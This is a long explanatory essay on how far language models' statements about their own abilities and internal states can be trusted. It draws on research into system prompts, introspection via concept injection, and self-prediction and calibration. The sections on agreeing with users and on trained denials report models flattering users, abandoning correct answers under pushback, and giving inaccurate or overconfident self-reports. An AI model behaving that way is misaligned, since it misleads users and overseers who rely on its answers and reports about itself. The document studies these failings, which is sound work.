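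The documents therefore do not support the common suspicion that companies train their models to deny creativity. The constitution's sections on honesty and on Claude's nature contain no such instruction, and a flat denial would go against their guidance. But training may still have this effect. OpenAI says the public Model Spec may omit some details, although it calls the text fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as described. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated this warning with the October revision. Even if a company sincerely asks for calibrated self-reports, its raters may reward the humbler of two short answers.

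### When "I can't" is about the set-up

Some denials have a simpler cause, which is that the model has the wrong information about the product it is running in.

A model can use a web browser or a code interpreter only if it is told that the surrounding program offers one. According to OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the system prompt or a developer message lists each available tool, along with what it does and how to call it.

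If the model's list of tools leaves out a web browser, then "I can't search the web" is true in that conversation, even if the same model can search the web in another product. Such statements are less reliable for abilities that don't need to be listed, such as reading images. GPT-6.2, for example, accepts both images and text through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. If a developer connects to such a model without describing it, the model might well answer that it can only read text, because that was true of most chatbots for years and the pretraining text describes many such chatbots. The developer could check by sending it a picture.

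Product changes cause models both to overstate and to understate their abilities. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, the model could not generate images, and the company referred users to GPT-4o, o3 or o4-mini. In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a separate workspace for writing and code, from two GPT-5.5 models, but paying users could still open it with older ones. A model that learned about canvas from its training text may offer it after losing access to it if the system prompt doesn't mention the removal.

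The amount of thinking behind an answer can change even when the model's name doesn't. OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026, and accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too, which it restored on 4 February. ChatGPT may also switch users to a smaller model once they reach a usage limit. What "I" can do in a chat window may therefore change within days, and the model has information about the change only if its training data or the conversation mentions it.

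A chatbot may also say "I can't" because its instructions forbid something. The constitution gives the example of an airline that tells its customer service chatbot not to discuss the weather, presumably so that nobody takes its remarks as a forecast of delays. Claude should then tell customers that it can't discuss the weather, as an employee following company policy would, even though it knows plenty about the subject. Companies can also limit Claude to certain tasks or give it another name and personality, though Claude should never directly deny being Claude. If a shop's chatbot says it "cannot" write a sonnet, the shop's instructions are probably the reason.

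### Agreeing with the user

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a view they have just expressed. It can come from the same training that produces modesty. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement higher and training will amplify it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found evidence for both parts of this explanation. In a large set of human comparisons, matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer a rater would choose. The researchers also tested five chatbots. In one test, they replied to a correct answer by saying that they didn't think it was right and asking whether the model was sure. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of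 the questions. That model is long obsolete, but the result is still a reason to be wary of such admissions, since mild doubt was enough to produce them even after a correct answer.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

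OpenAI had asked for the opposite behaviour two months earlier, in its February 2025 Model Spec. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes the document as calling for a "firm sounding board" for ideas, not "a sponge that doles out praise". 24 Канал's *ChatGPT станет другим* reports that, under the same version, ChatGPT should give the same factual answer however a user words the question. The October 2026 revision keeps this principle. According to Infobae, a user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because the user seems to want it.

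The revision illustrates this with a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should not slant its account to fit the user's politics. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi worries about what a model will infer from its developer having to spell this out. On the day it published the revision, OpenAI also updated the GPT-6 model for free users to reduce "overly flattering language", so it evidently did not think the problem was solved.

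A sycophantic model's statements about itself will depend on what the user seems to believe. Sycophancy would explain why ChatGPT agreed with Maciej, but so would training on old text about machines or on ratings from people who liked modesty. One conversation cannot separate these explanations when every conclusion proposed in it points the same way. A user who begins by praising the model's originality may get an opposite answer that is just as quotable.

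### Experiments with roles and rewording

Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers even when the user expresses no view. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 models a standard personality questionnaire, using three prompts from earlier studies that asked for essentially the same thing. The models' personality scores differed significantly between prompts, and changed again when the order of the answer options was reversed. A person's scores might also move a little, but nobody would expect these changes to make someone more outgoing.

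Telling a model that it is a different model also strongly affects its answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* found that when some models were told they were a competitor's model, their favouritism shifted to that competitor, which they associated with good qualities. Models learn about the leading AI systems mostly through reputation, so assigning an identity in a system prompt could plausibly change how capable a model says it is without changing its actual ability.

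The largest reported shifts are in what models say about having experiences. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) had models from several companies focus on their own act of focusing, then asked what, if anything, they were experiencing. The models usually described an experience, but after control prompts most denied having any. It is unclear whether the self-focus prompt uncovered something or only set up a kind of writing in which such descriptions are normal. Either way, a quotation from one of these models is uninformative without the prompt that led to it.

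None of these experiments asked about creativity. Wording may have less effect on answers about ability because they are easier to check, but the answer to a question as vague as "Can you truly innovate?" is hardly easier to check.

Claude's constitution distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. If a user tells Claude to play a gloomy robot that has never had an idea, Claude is not lying when it says in character that it has never had one. But a screenshot of the reply may leave out the instruction, which can make the claim look sincere. The model may not even have written the reply. Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can insert "assistant" messages themselves, and the model will continue the conversation as if it had written them.

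### A check on the wording

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test whether its self-report depends on the wording of the question by asking three versions of it. The first names a task and the conditions, such as "Could you write a short proof of a result that is not in the published literature, with an hour of computing time and a Python interpreter? Answer yes or no, then explain." The other two are otherwise identical, but one opens with "I've read that models like you can't come up with anything new" and the other with "I've read that models like you now make original discoveries".

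The user should ask each version of the question in a new conversation, because a model that has already called itself unoriginal is likely to do so again. Many chatbots now carry over information from earlier conversations, so the user should also switch off memory and custom instructions. They should record the date, the model's name and which tools are on.

Ten repetitions of each version will reveal a large effect. Suppose the model answers yes five times out of ten to the neutral question, once after the discouraging opening and nine times after the encouraging one. The answer then depends mostly on the opening sentence, and quoting any one of the thirty replies would be misleading. A difference of five yeses against seven is not evidence that the wording matters, because a model that says yes half the time will give anywhere from two to eight yeses in about 98% of sets of ten.

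If the model answers no nearly every time, whatever the opening, sycophancy is an unlikely explanation, but the answer could still be wrong. The chatbot in the worked example would pass this check because it gives the modest answer 98% of the time, whether or not it could write the proof. It does so because a small majority of raters preferred that answer.

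## Whether a model has inside knowledge of itself

A model could have a source of information about itself other than text. The network computes many intermediate numbers to produce each token, and these might contain information about the model that is not on any web page. Many people who write about chatbots doubt that a model can report any of this information. *AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a chatbot explaining its answer is making up a justification of the kind people write, and that it "has no mechanism or training to do real introspection". Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, similarly argues that such explanations do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* illustrates the point by confronting ChatGPT with advice it had supposedly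 given a month earlier to hire a giraffe as chief executive.

These writers are right that a model can give a fluent account of itself that isn't based on any self-knowledge, but that doesn't show that all such accounts are baseless. People invent explanations too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often give confident but wrong reasons for their own behaviour. Yet a person can usually say correctly whether they have a headache. To find out whether a model has any comparable self-knowledge, researchers need a way to tell a real report from a plausible invention.

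### Four conditions for introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) proposes four conditions that a model's description of its own internal state must meet to count as introspection. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested its Claude models.

A model's description of its own state shows inside knowledge only if it is accurate and grounded. A grounded description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it learned the phrase in training and would repeat it whatever was going on inside it. The modest answers in the worked example about raters are not grounded either.

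Lindsey's third condition, internality, requires the state to influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model fails this condition if it works out that a user has tricked it into ignoring its rules by rereading its own strange replies, because any other reader of the conversation could have done the same.

The last condition, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. If an experimenter stimulates the part of a model that makes it produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about, the model can begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the stimulation will supply "love". The sentence is accurate and grounded, but the model never registered anything about its own state before the word came out. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model detects an unexpected thought, because the stimulated word doesn't answer that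 question. To say yes, the model has to register in some form that its state is unusual. Lindsey concedes that this is only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

### Putting a concept into the network

Lindsey's main experiment, concept injection, relies on the fact that researchers can change a network's internal numbers directly. A language model processes text in dozens of layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, and each layer adjusts the list before passing it on. The experiment has these steps:

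1. Send the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer, just before the reply begins.
2. Do the same with many other words, and subtract their average from the activations for "bread". The difference, v, roughly represents what is specific to bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
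4. On some trials, add the difference to the activations while the model reads the question and answers it: new activations = old activations + α × v, where α sets the strength.
5. On the remaining trials, change nothing and count how often the model claims to detect a thought anyway.

The text is identical in both kinds of trial, so the model cannot find the answer by reading it. Lindsey counted a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the word, and wrote coherently. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials, none of the released models falsely reported a detection.

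Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yeses. This suggests that injection doesn't make the model more likely to say yes in general. An injection of "bread" might still make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore added an instruction to talk about any concept if the model detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention bread without claiming to detect a thought, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

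In some failed trials, the model denied detecting an injected concept but still used the word for it. After an injection of "ocean", it said that it detected nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". With "amphitheaters", it denied detecting a thought, then used the word in the next sentence. It remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Strong injections produced garbled text. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Even in successful trials, nothing confirms the colourful details, such as the claim that a thought felt like a whisper.

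In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's answer to an unrelated prompt and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. It was apparently checking the reply against its earlier internal state, which is some evidence that a chatbot can do more than reread the conversation. But the check is easy to fool, since the model accepted a word it had not written.

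### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Among coherent replies at the best layers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its 30 or 50 control trials. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 13%.

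Their wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one, at 21%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They sometimes guess the right word because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it.

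The researchers tested this by replacing the "Ok" with which the model normally acknowledges the instructions, before the question comes, with the concept itself, such as "Bread". This visible hint raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11, so the two abilities seem to depend at least partly on different processes. Nisbett and Wilson describe something similar in people, who can tell that something has affected them but invent the explanation.

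Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often when the researchers asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at one of the settings where this problem was small, injected Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to any of these, so there is still an effect, but part of the raw detection rate comes from Qwen's readiness to say yes to strange questions.

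### Trained denials can hide what a model detects

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), traced how the answer forms inside Gemma3-27B, one of Google's open models. By default, a group of internal features, which the researchers call gates, pushes the model towards answering no. An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer yes.

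Gemma acquired this ability in post-training. Before then, it claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials whether or not one had been injected, so its answers carried no information. The researchers could follow the change more closely in OLMo, a model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Training OLMo to imitate good example answers did not help, but the ability appeared once the developers trained it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Preference training can therefore give a model this ability as well as make it sound modest.

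Post-training also suppressed some correct reports. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, much as they learn to refuse harmful requests. They removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusals. At a low injection strength, detection then rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

These rates allow a calculation of how much each answer is worth. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection. For the ordinary Gemma, the probability of an injection after a "no" is:

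0.892 / (0.892 + 1) = 47%

The probability was 50% before the answer, so the denial provides almost no evidence. A "yes" is strong evidence, since the model raised no false alarms. A model's positive reports can therefore be very reliable even if its denials are nearly uninformative. With the refusal direction removed, a "no" lowers the probability to 28%, and a "yes" raises it to 90%.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied almost every injection, although its middle layers contained clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document mostly changed answers that had been wrong, whereas a purely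 sycophantic model would have said yes more often whether or not there was an injection.

In these experiments, researchers found a hidden signal of a disturbance they had just created. Nobody has found a hidden estimate of a model's own creativity in the same way, so the experiments don't support treating "I cannot innovate" as another trained denial with a truer estimate behind it.

### Whether a model knows more than an outsider

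A model may also describe itself correctly by using knowledge that any careful observer has. Privileged access would give it an advantage over that observer. Binder and colleagues tested for this advantage in *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked a model, M1, to predict properties of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A different model, M2, was trained on records of M1's behaviour and then asked to predict the same properties of M1. M1 predicted itself better than M2 did, which suggested that it was using something the records did not contain. Their summary, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, suggests that such a model could tell people true things about itself that differ from one model to another and are not fully specified by its training data.

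The models needed extra training to do this, and a simple possible explanation for their success is that M1, when asked how it would answer a prompt, partly computes the answer and then describes it. M2 is a different network and would compute a different answer. This gives a model an advantage over an outsider, but only when the behaviour is short enough to compute on the spot. A model can't run through a week of mathematical research in the time it takes to say whether the research would succeed.

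Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, offer a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare the looser definition to the case of a patient who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken during sleep. The patient can correctly say that they have a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer.

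Their experiment was about sampling temperature, the setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before the program draws a token. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If one token is 1.67 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 2.8 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 1.3 times as likely at T = 2. High temperatures therefore produce more surprising text.

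Song and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also said "high" more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) than after writing about elephants. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than random guessing.

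The test is hard for models because the program applies the temperature after the network has finished its computation, so the network never receives the setting. It could only infer it, for instance from a mismatch between the tokens to which it had assigned high probability and those the program drew. The experiment is good evidence that models answered from the style of the text, but weaker evidence about states inside the network.

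### What an odd prompt does to the injection test

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines tests that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one test, experimenters sort sentences into two groups according to the activations each sentence produces in a model. They show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. Models do better than chance, which might mean they can read their own activations.

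Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. It matched or beat the models' accuracy, so the words alone were enough to reach that accuracy. When the researchers derived the labels from an arbitrary pattern in the activations that was unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did barely better than they would have by always picking the more common label. In another test, models had to predict how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted. A classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models.

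Concept injection avoids this problem because the text never changes. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that left the activations alone but opened the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the ordinary injection test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when given a choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no intervention, the models could not reliably tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general, but not that models are incapable of introspection. They could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models.

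How damaging this is depends on what introspection is taken to require. An instruction to be obsessed with bread presumably changes a model's activations too, so a model that reports something unusual may be right about its state and wrong about the cause. People make the same mistake when they blame nerves for a racing heart that was caused by coffee. But Singh and colleagues want evidence that the network represents its own states as such, and a simple alarm that goes off when activations grow too large would give the same answers without doing so.

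Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that is harder to pass by only detecting that something has changed. They marked ten positions in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which position they had changed. Three smaller open models named the right position on 44% to 66% of the injected trials, averaged over several ways of labelling the positions, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. The models did not succeed when the researchers instead added a random disturbance of the same size or wrote the concept into the text at that position.

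These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The results also depended on how the positions were labeled. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A set of 32 heads, at most about 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers restored those 32 heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the later heads still carried the location. Like Macar and colleagues, they had found a network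 that can hold information about its own state while giving an answer that contradicts it.

Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internally caused change as introspection if it meets Lindsey's conditions, so their disagreement with Singh is partly about what the word means. The experimental results are fairly consistent with each other. Some models have limited and unreliable access to disturbances in their own activations, and little access to the causes. Claims that a chatbot has no mechanism at all for such access are now out of date.

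### From internal states to behaviour

A user who asks about a model's abilities wants to know what it will do, not what its activations are when it answers. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether models could answer simple questions about their own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. Each model then said that a short misleading addition to the problem would not change its answer. With the addition, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

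Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a small task would use certain built-in functions, but it did so in only one of five attempts. Its stated reason was that most programmers would use them, which is a sensible guess about programmers in general. Zeng and colleagues improved such predictions in three families of open models by training the models on examples, but found no consistent sign that the improvement came from privileged access.

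Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much larger test. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, including bias, sycophancy, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and the ability to answer exam questions. Six of the twelve model entries were small or medium models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without step-by-step reasoning.

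Each evaluation consists of many situations, and the researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way in each. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each situation is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. The model then predicted these rates. Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of +1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they do not track them at all.

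They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and collected the other models' predictions and results. If a model has inside knowledge of itself, its predictions about itself should be more accurate than these. The table gives the average over the evaluations and, separately, the result for the one that measured ability.

| Basis of the prediction | All evaluations | Ability only |
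|---|---|---|
| Model about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Model about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Model about itself, given its own past results | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Outside model, given the same past results | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| Model about itself, shown the exact questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
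| Other models about themselves, shown the exact questions (average) | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured results (average) | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Predictions made from a description were nearly useless, partly because models often gave the same answer for every situation, such as that they would never give in to pushback. A constant prediction scores zero. Predictions improved when models saw the exact questions, but they improved about as much when the questions were about AI agents in general. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so naming the model had no clear effect.

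The other comparisons support the same conclusion. An outside model given a model's past results predicted that model better than the model predicted itself from the same record. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves also fitted other models almost as well (+0.25) as they fitted the model that made them (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly have a theory of how AI assistants behave, which they could have learned from text.

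More capable models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to +0.17, so a small improvement is still possible. When frontier models did predict themselves better, they also predicted other models better.

### A favourable bias, and what the ability test leaves out

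Asking a model about itself made its predictions more favourable but not more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models could see the exact questions. On the ability evaluation, where a high rate is good, asking a model about itself raised the predicted score. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs repeating.

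This can be reconciled with Variengien's finding that recent models underrate themselves. A model might rate itself above its picture of a typical AI agent and still underrate itself if that picture is out of date. Modesty about originality may also come from training that has no effect on how a model predicts its exam results.

The ability column looks like a decisive defeat for self-report, since other models' results predict a model almost twice as well as its own forecast does. But models largely find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to one model:

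share specific to the model = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation with the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. The share was about 0.04 for ability, compared with up to 0.97 for evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies. Self-knowledge could therefore add almost nothing on ability, so failing to find it there is only weak evidence that models lack it. The failures are stronger evidence on evaluations where models differ a lot but still could not pick out their own tendencies.

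A correlation also ignores the overall level. If one model answers 90% of the questions correctly and another 60%, but both score lower on law than on biology by the same margin, their results correlate perfectly. The +0.83 therefore means that a user can predict fairly well from rival models' scores where a new model will be relatively strong or weak, but not what its scores will be. Someone who asks a chatbot how capable it is wants to know the overall level more than the ranking of subjects.

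### Why looking inward may not reveal an ability

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason why their results differ from those of the injection experiments. An injected concept is present in a forward pass, a single run of the network that produces the probabilities for one token, so another part of the network can respond to it during that run. The rate at which a model gives in to pushback across many subjects results from applying the same parameters to many prompts, so it is not present in any single forward pass.

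Training can sometimes enable a model to report its own general tendencies. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose products on behalf of 100 invented characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, was buying a washing machine, and his choices followed weights on five attributes, including noise and price. The model saw the choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked it, in a separate conversation, how much each attribute mattered.

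Early in training, the preferences revealed by the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its descriptions of those preferences correlated at only 0.25 with its actual choices. Later the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to describe anything. Atkinson and colleagues also compared which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing. These parts overlapped much more in models with accurate descriptions, with a similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08. Those models apparently used the same stored information to describe their preferences as they did to choose.

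So a model can sometimes know about a pattern over many cases. A preference for quiet washing machines has to influence every choice, so the network must store something like it. But training on proofs need not leave any record of how often the model finds them. If Blandfort and Pawar's explanation is right, the network may be able to find proofs without containing any measure of that skill.

Creativity adds a further difficulty because it depends partly on facts outside the network. Whether an idea is new to humanity depends on what other people have published, and whether a proposed drug is valuable depends on what it does in patients. Whether a model can innovate also depends on the tools and number of attempts it is allowed. A model could therefore report all its internal states correctly and still lack the information needed to answer "Can you innovate?" A forecast of whether it can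 solve a specific problem is more likely to draw on inside knowledge, because the network has at least processed the problem before answering.

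## How well models predict their own success

A model's forecasts of its success on particular tasks may be too high or too low overall, and they may fail to separate the problems it solves from the ones it doesn't. Researchers measure these two errors separately because a model can make one without the other.

### Level and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its success rates, so that it solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. A simpler measure looks only at the averages:

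overconfidence = average forecast − share of tasks solved

A negative value means that the model is underconfident.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a model's forecasts rank the tasks it solved above the tasks it failed. Among all possible pairs of one solved and one failed task, the AUROC is the share in which the solved task had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. Random forecasts score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

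Suppose a model forecasts 0.9 for five tasks and solves four of them, then forecasts 0.6 for another five and solves one. Its average forecast is 0.75 and it solves half of the tasks, so its overconfidence is 0.25. The five solved and five failed tasks make 25 pairs. In 16 pairs the solved task had the higher forecast, eight pairs are ties, and one pair is the wrong way round:

AUROC = (16 + 8 × 0.5) / 25 = 0.80

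These forecasts rank the tasks well but are too high. An outsider who has seen the results can correct them by reading 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.2, which keeps the ranking. A model that forecasts 0.5 for every task and solves half of them is not overconfident, but no correction can make its forecasts useful for choosing between tasks, because they are all the same.

Forecasts that are wrong in their overall level do more harm when the model acts on them. If each task pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, a task with success probability p has an expected profit of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it is worth attempting when p is above 0.5. The model in the example would attempt all ten tasks and break even. With the corrected forecasts, it would attempt only the first five and earn $3.

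In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that large models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the options of multiple-choice questions. They also distinguished the probability that an answer the model has already written is correct from the probability that the model knows the answer, estimated before it writes one. Models trained to make the second kind of estimate could partly do so on new types of task, but their estimates were less well calibrated there. A chatbot's users normally see neither number, only what the model writes when they ask how sure it is, which can differ from the probabilities inside the network.

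### Forecasts about programming tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for written forecasts of their own success in three experiments. The first used 1,140 short Python problems. The prompt warned that failing a problem after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake" and asked only for a percentage. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem in its hidden reasoning and reported the result as a forecast.

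Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank the problems better, as measured by AUROC, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models still ranked the problems less well than several models from other companies.

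In the second experiment, models bet on their forecasts at the $1 stakes of the example above. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row. For each one, it gave a probability of success and accepted or declined, and it learned the outcome if it accepted. The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems, so half of the contracts were bad. A perfect forecaster would accept the other half and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered, while a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average.

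All the models remained overconfident after experiencing failure. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. But it got no better at ranking tasks by its chance of success, and its average forecast fell only modestly. It had mainly become more cautious, much as the model in the example could start earning money by accepting only tasks with a forecast of at least 0.7.

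The models' decisions mostly followed a consistent cut-off in their stated probabilities. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But each model wrote its percentage and its decision in the same line, with the percentage first. A model that has just written "85%" is likely to write "YES" next, however it arrived at that number. The consistency is therefore better evidence that inflated forecasts lead to bad decisions than that the forecasts reflect hidden beliefs.

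In the third experiment, the researchers gave ten models 499 software problems, each of which required changes to an existing program. The models could issue up to 70 commands and had to update their forecast after every one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Only four of the ten models ranked the problems significantly better at the end than at the start.

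The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first made it better at distinguishing successes from failures. It also rose, more slowly, on problems they went on to fail, which later pushed the AUROC, the measure of that ability, below its starting value. For several of the models, the AUROC recovered when the researchers asked them to review their submitted work. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than the others. An agent's report late in a long job that it is now 90% sure of success is therefore not proof of progress, even if its confidence has risen.

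Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in these experiments. If the Claude trend has continued, current Claude models may forecast better. Barkan and colleagues also had no human results for the same tasks, and people are often overconfident too. They cite Cash and colleagues, who found that models predicted their own success on trivia questions and hand-drawn illustrations about as well as people did, or better.

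A good ranking also doesn't show that a model knows anything specific to itself. In the contract experiment, the good contracts were problems that every model could solve, so a general sense of which problems are hard would have been enough to rank them well. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models did about as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to sort groups of four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. Questions a model answered incorrectly counted as harder than those it answered correctly, and ties were broken by counting the question with the longer answer as harder. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models averaged 68.3%, compared with 68.7% for their counterparts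 without reasoning.

These results reflect predictions of success less than they seem to. The reasoning models answered 88% of the exam questions correctly. If a model's errors were independent, it would get one question right and the other wrong in only 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%, of the pairs. In the rest, the model was predicting which of its answers would be longer.

### Right answers behind "I do not know"

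On factual questions, some models make the opposite error. Qian and colleagues compared how many dated financial facts each model got right with how many it claimed to know. Random guessing would get about 27% right.

| Model | Right answers | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
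| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
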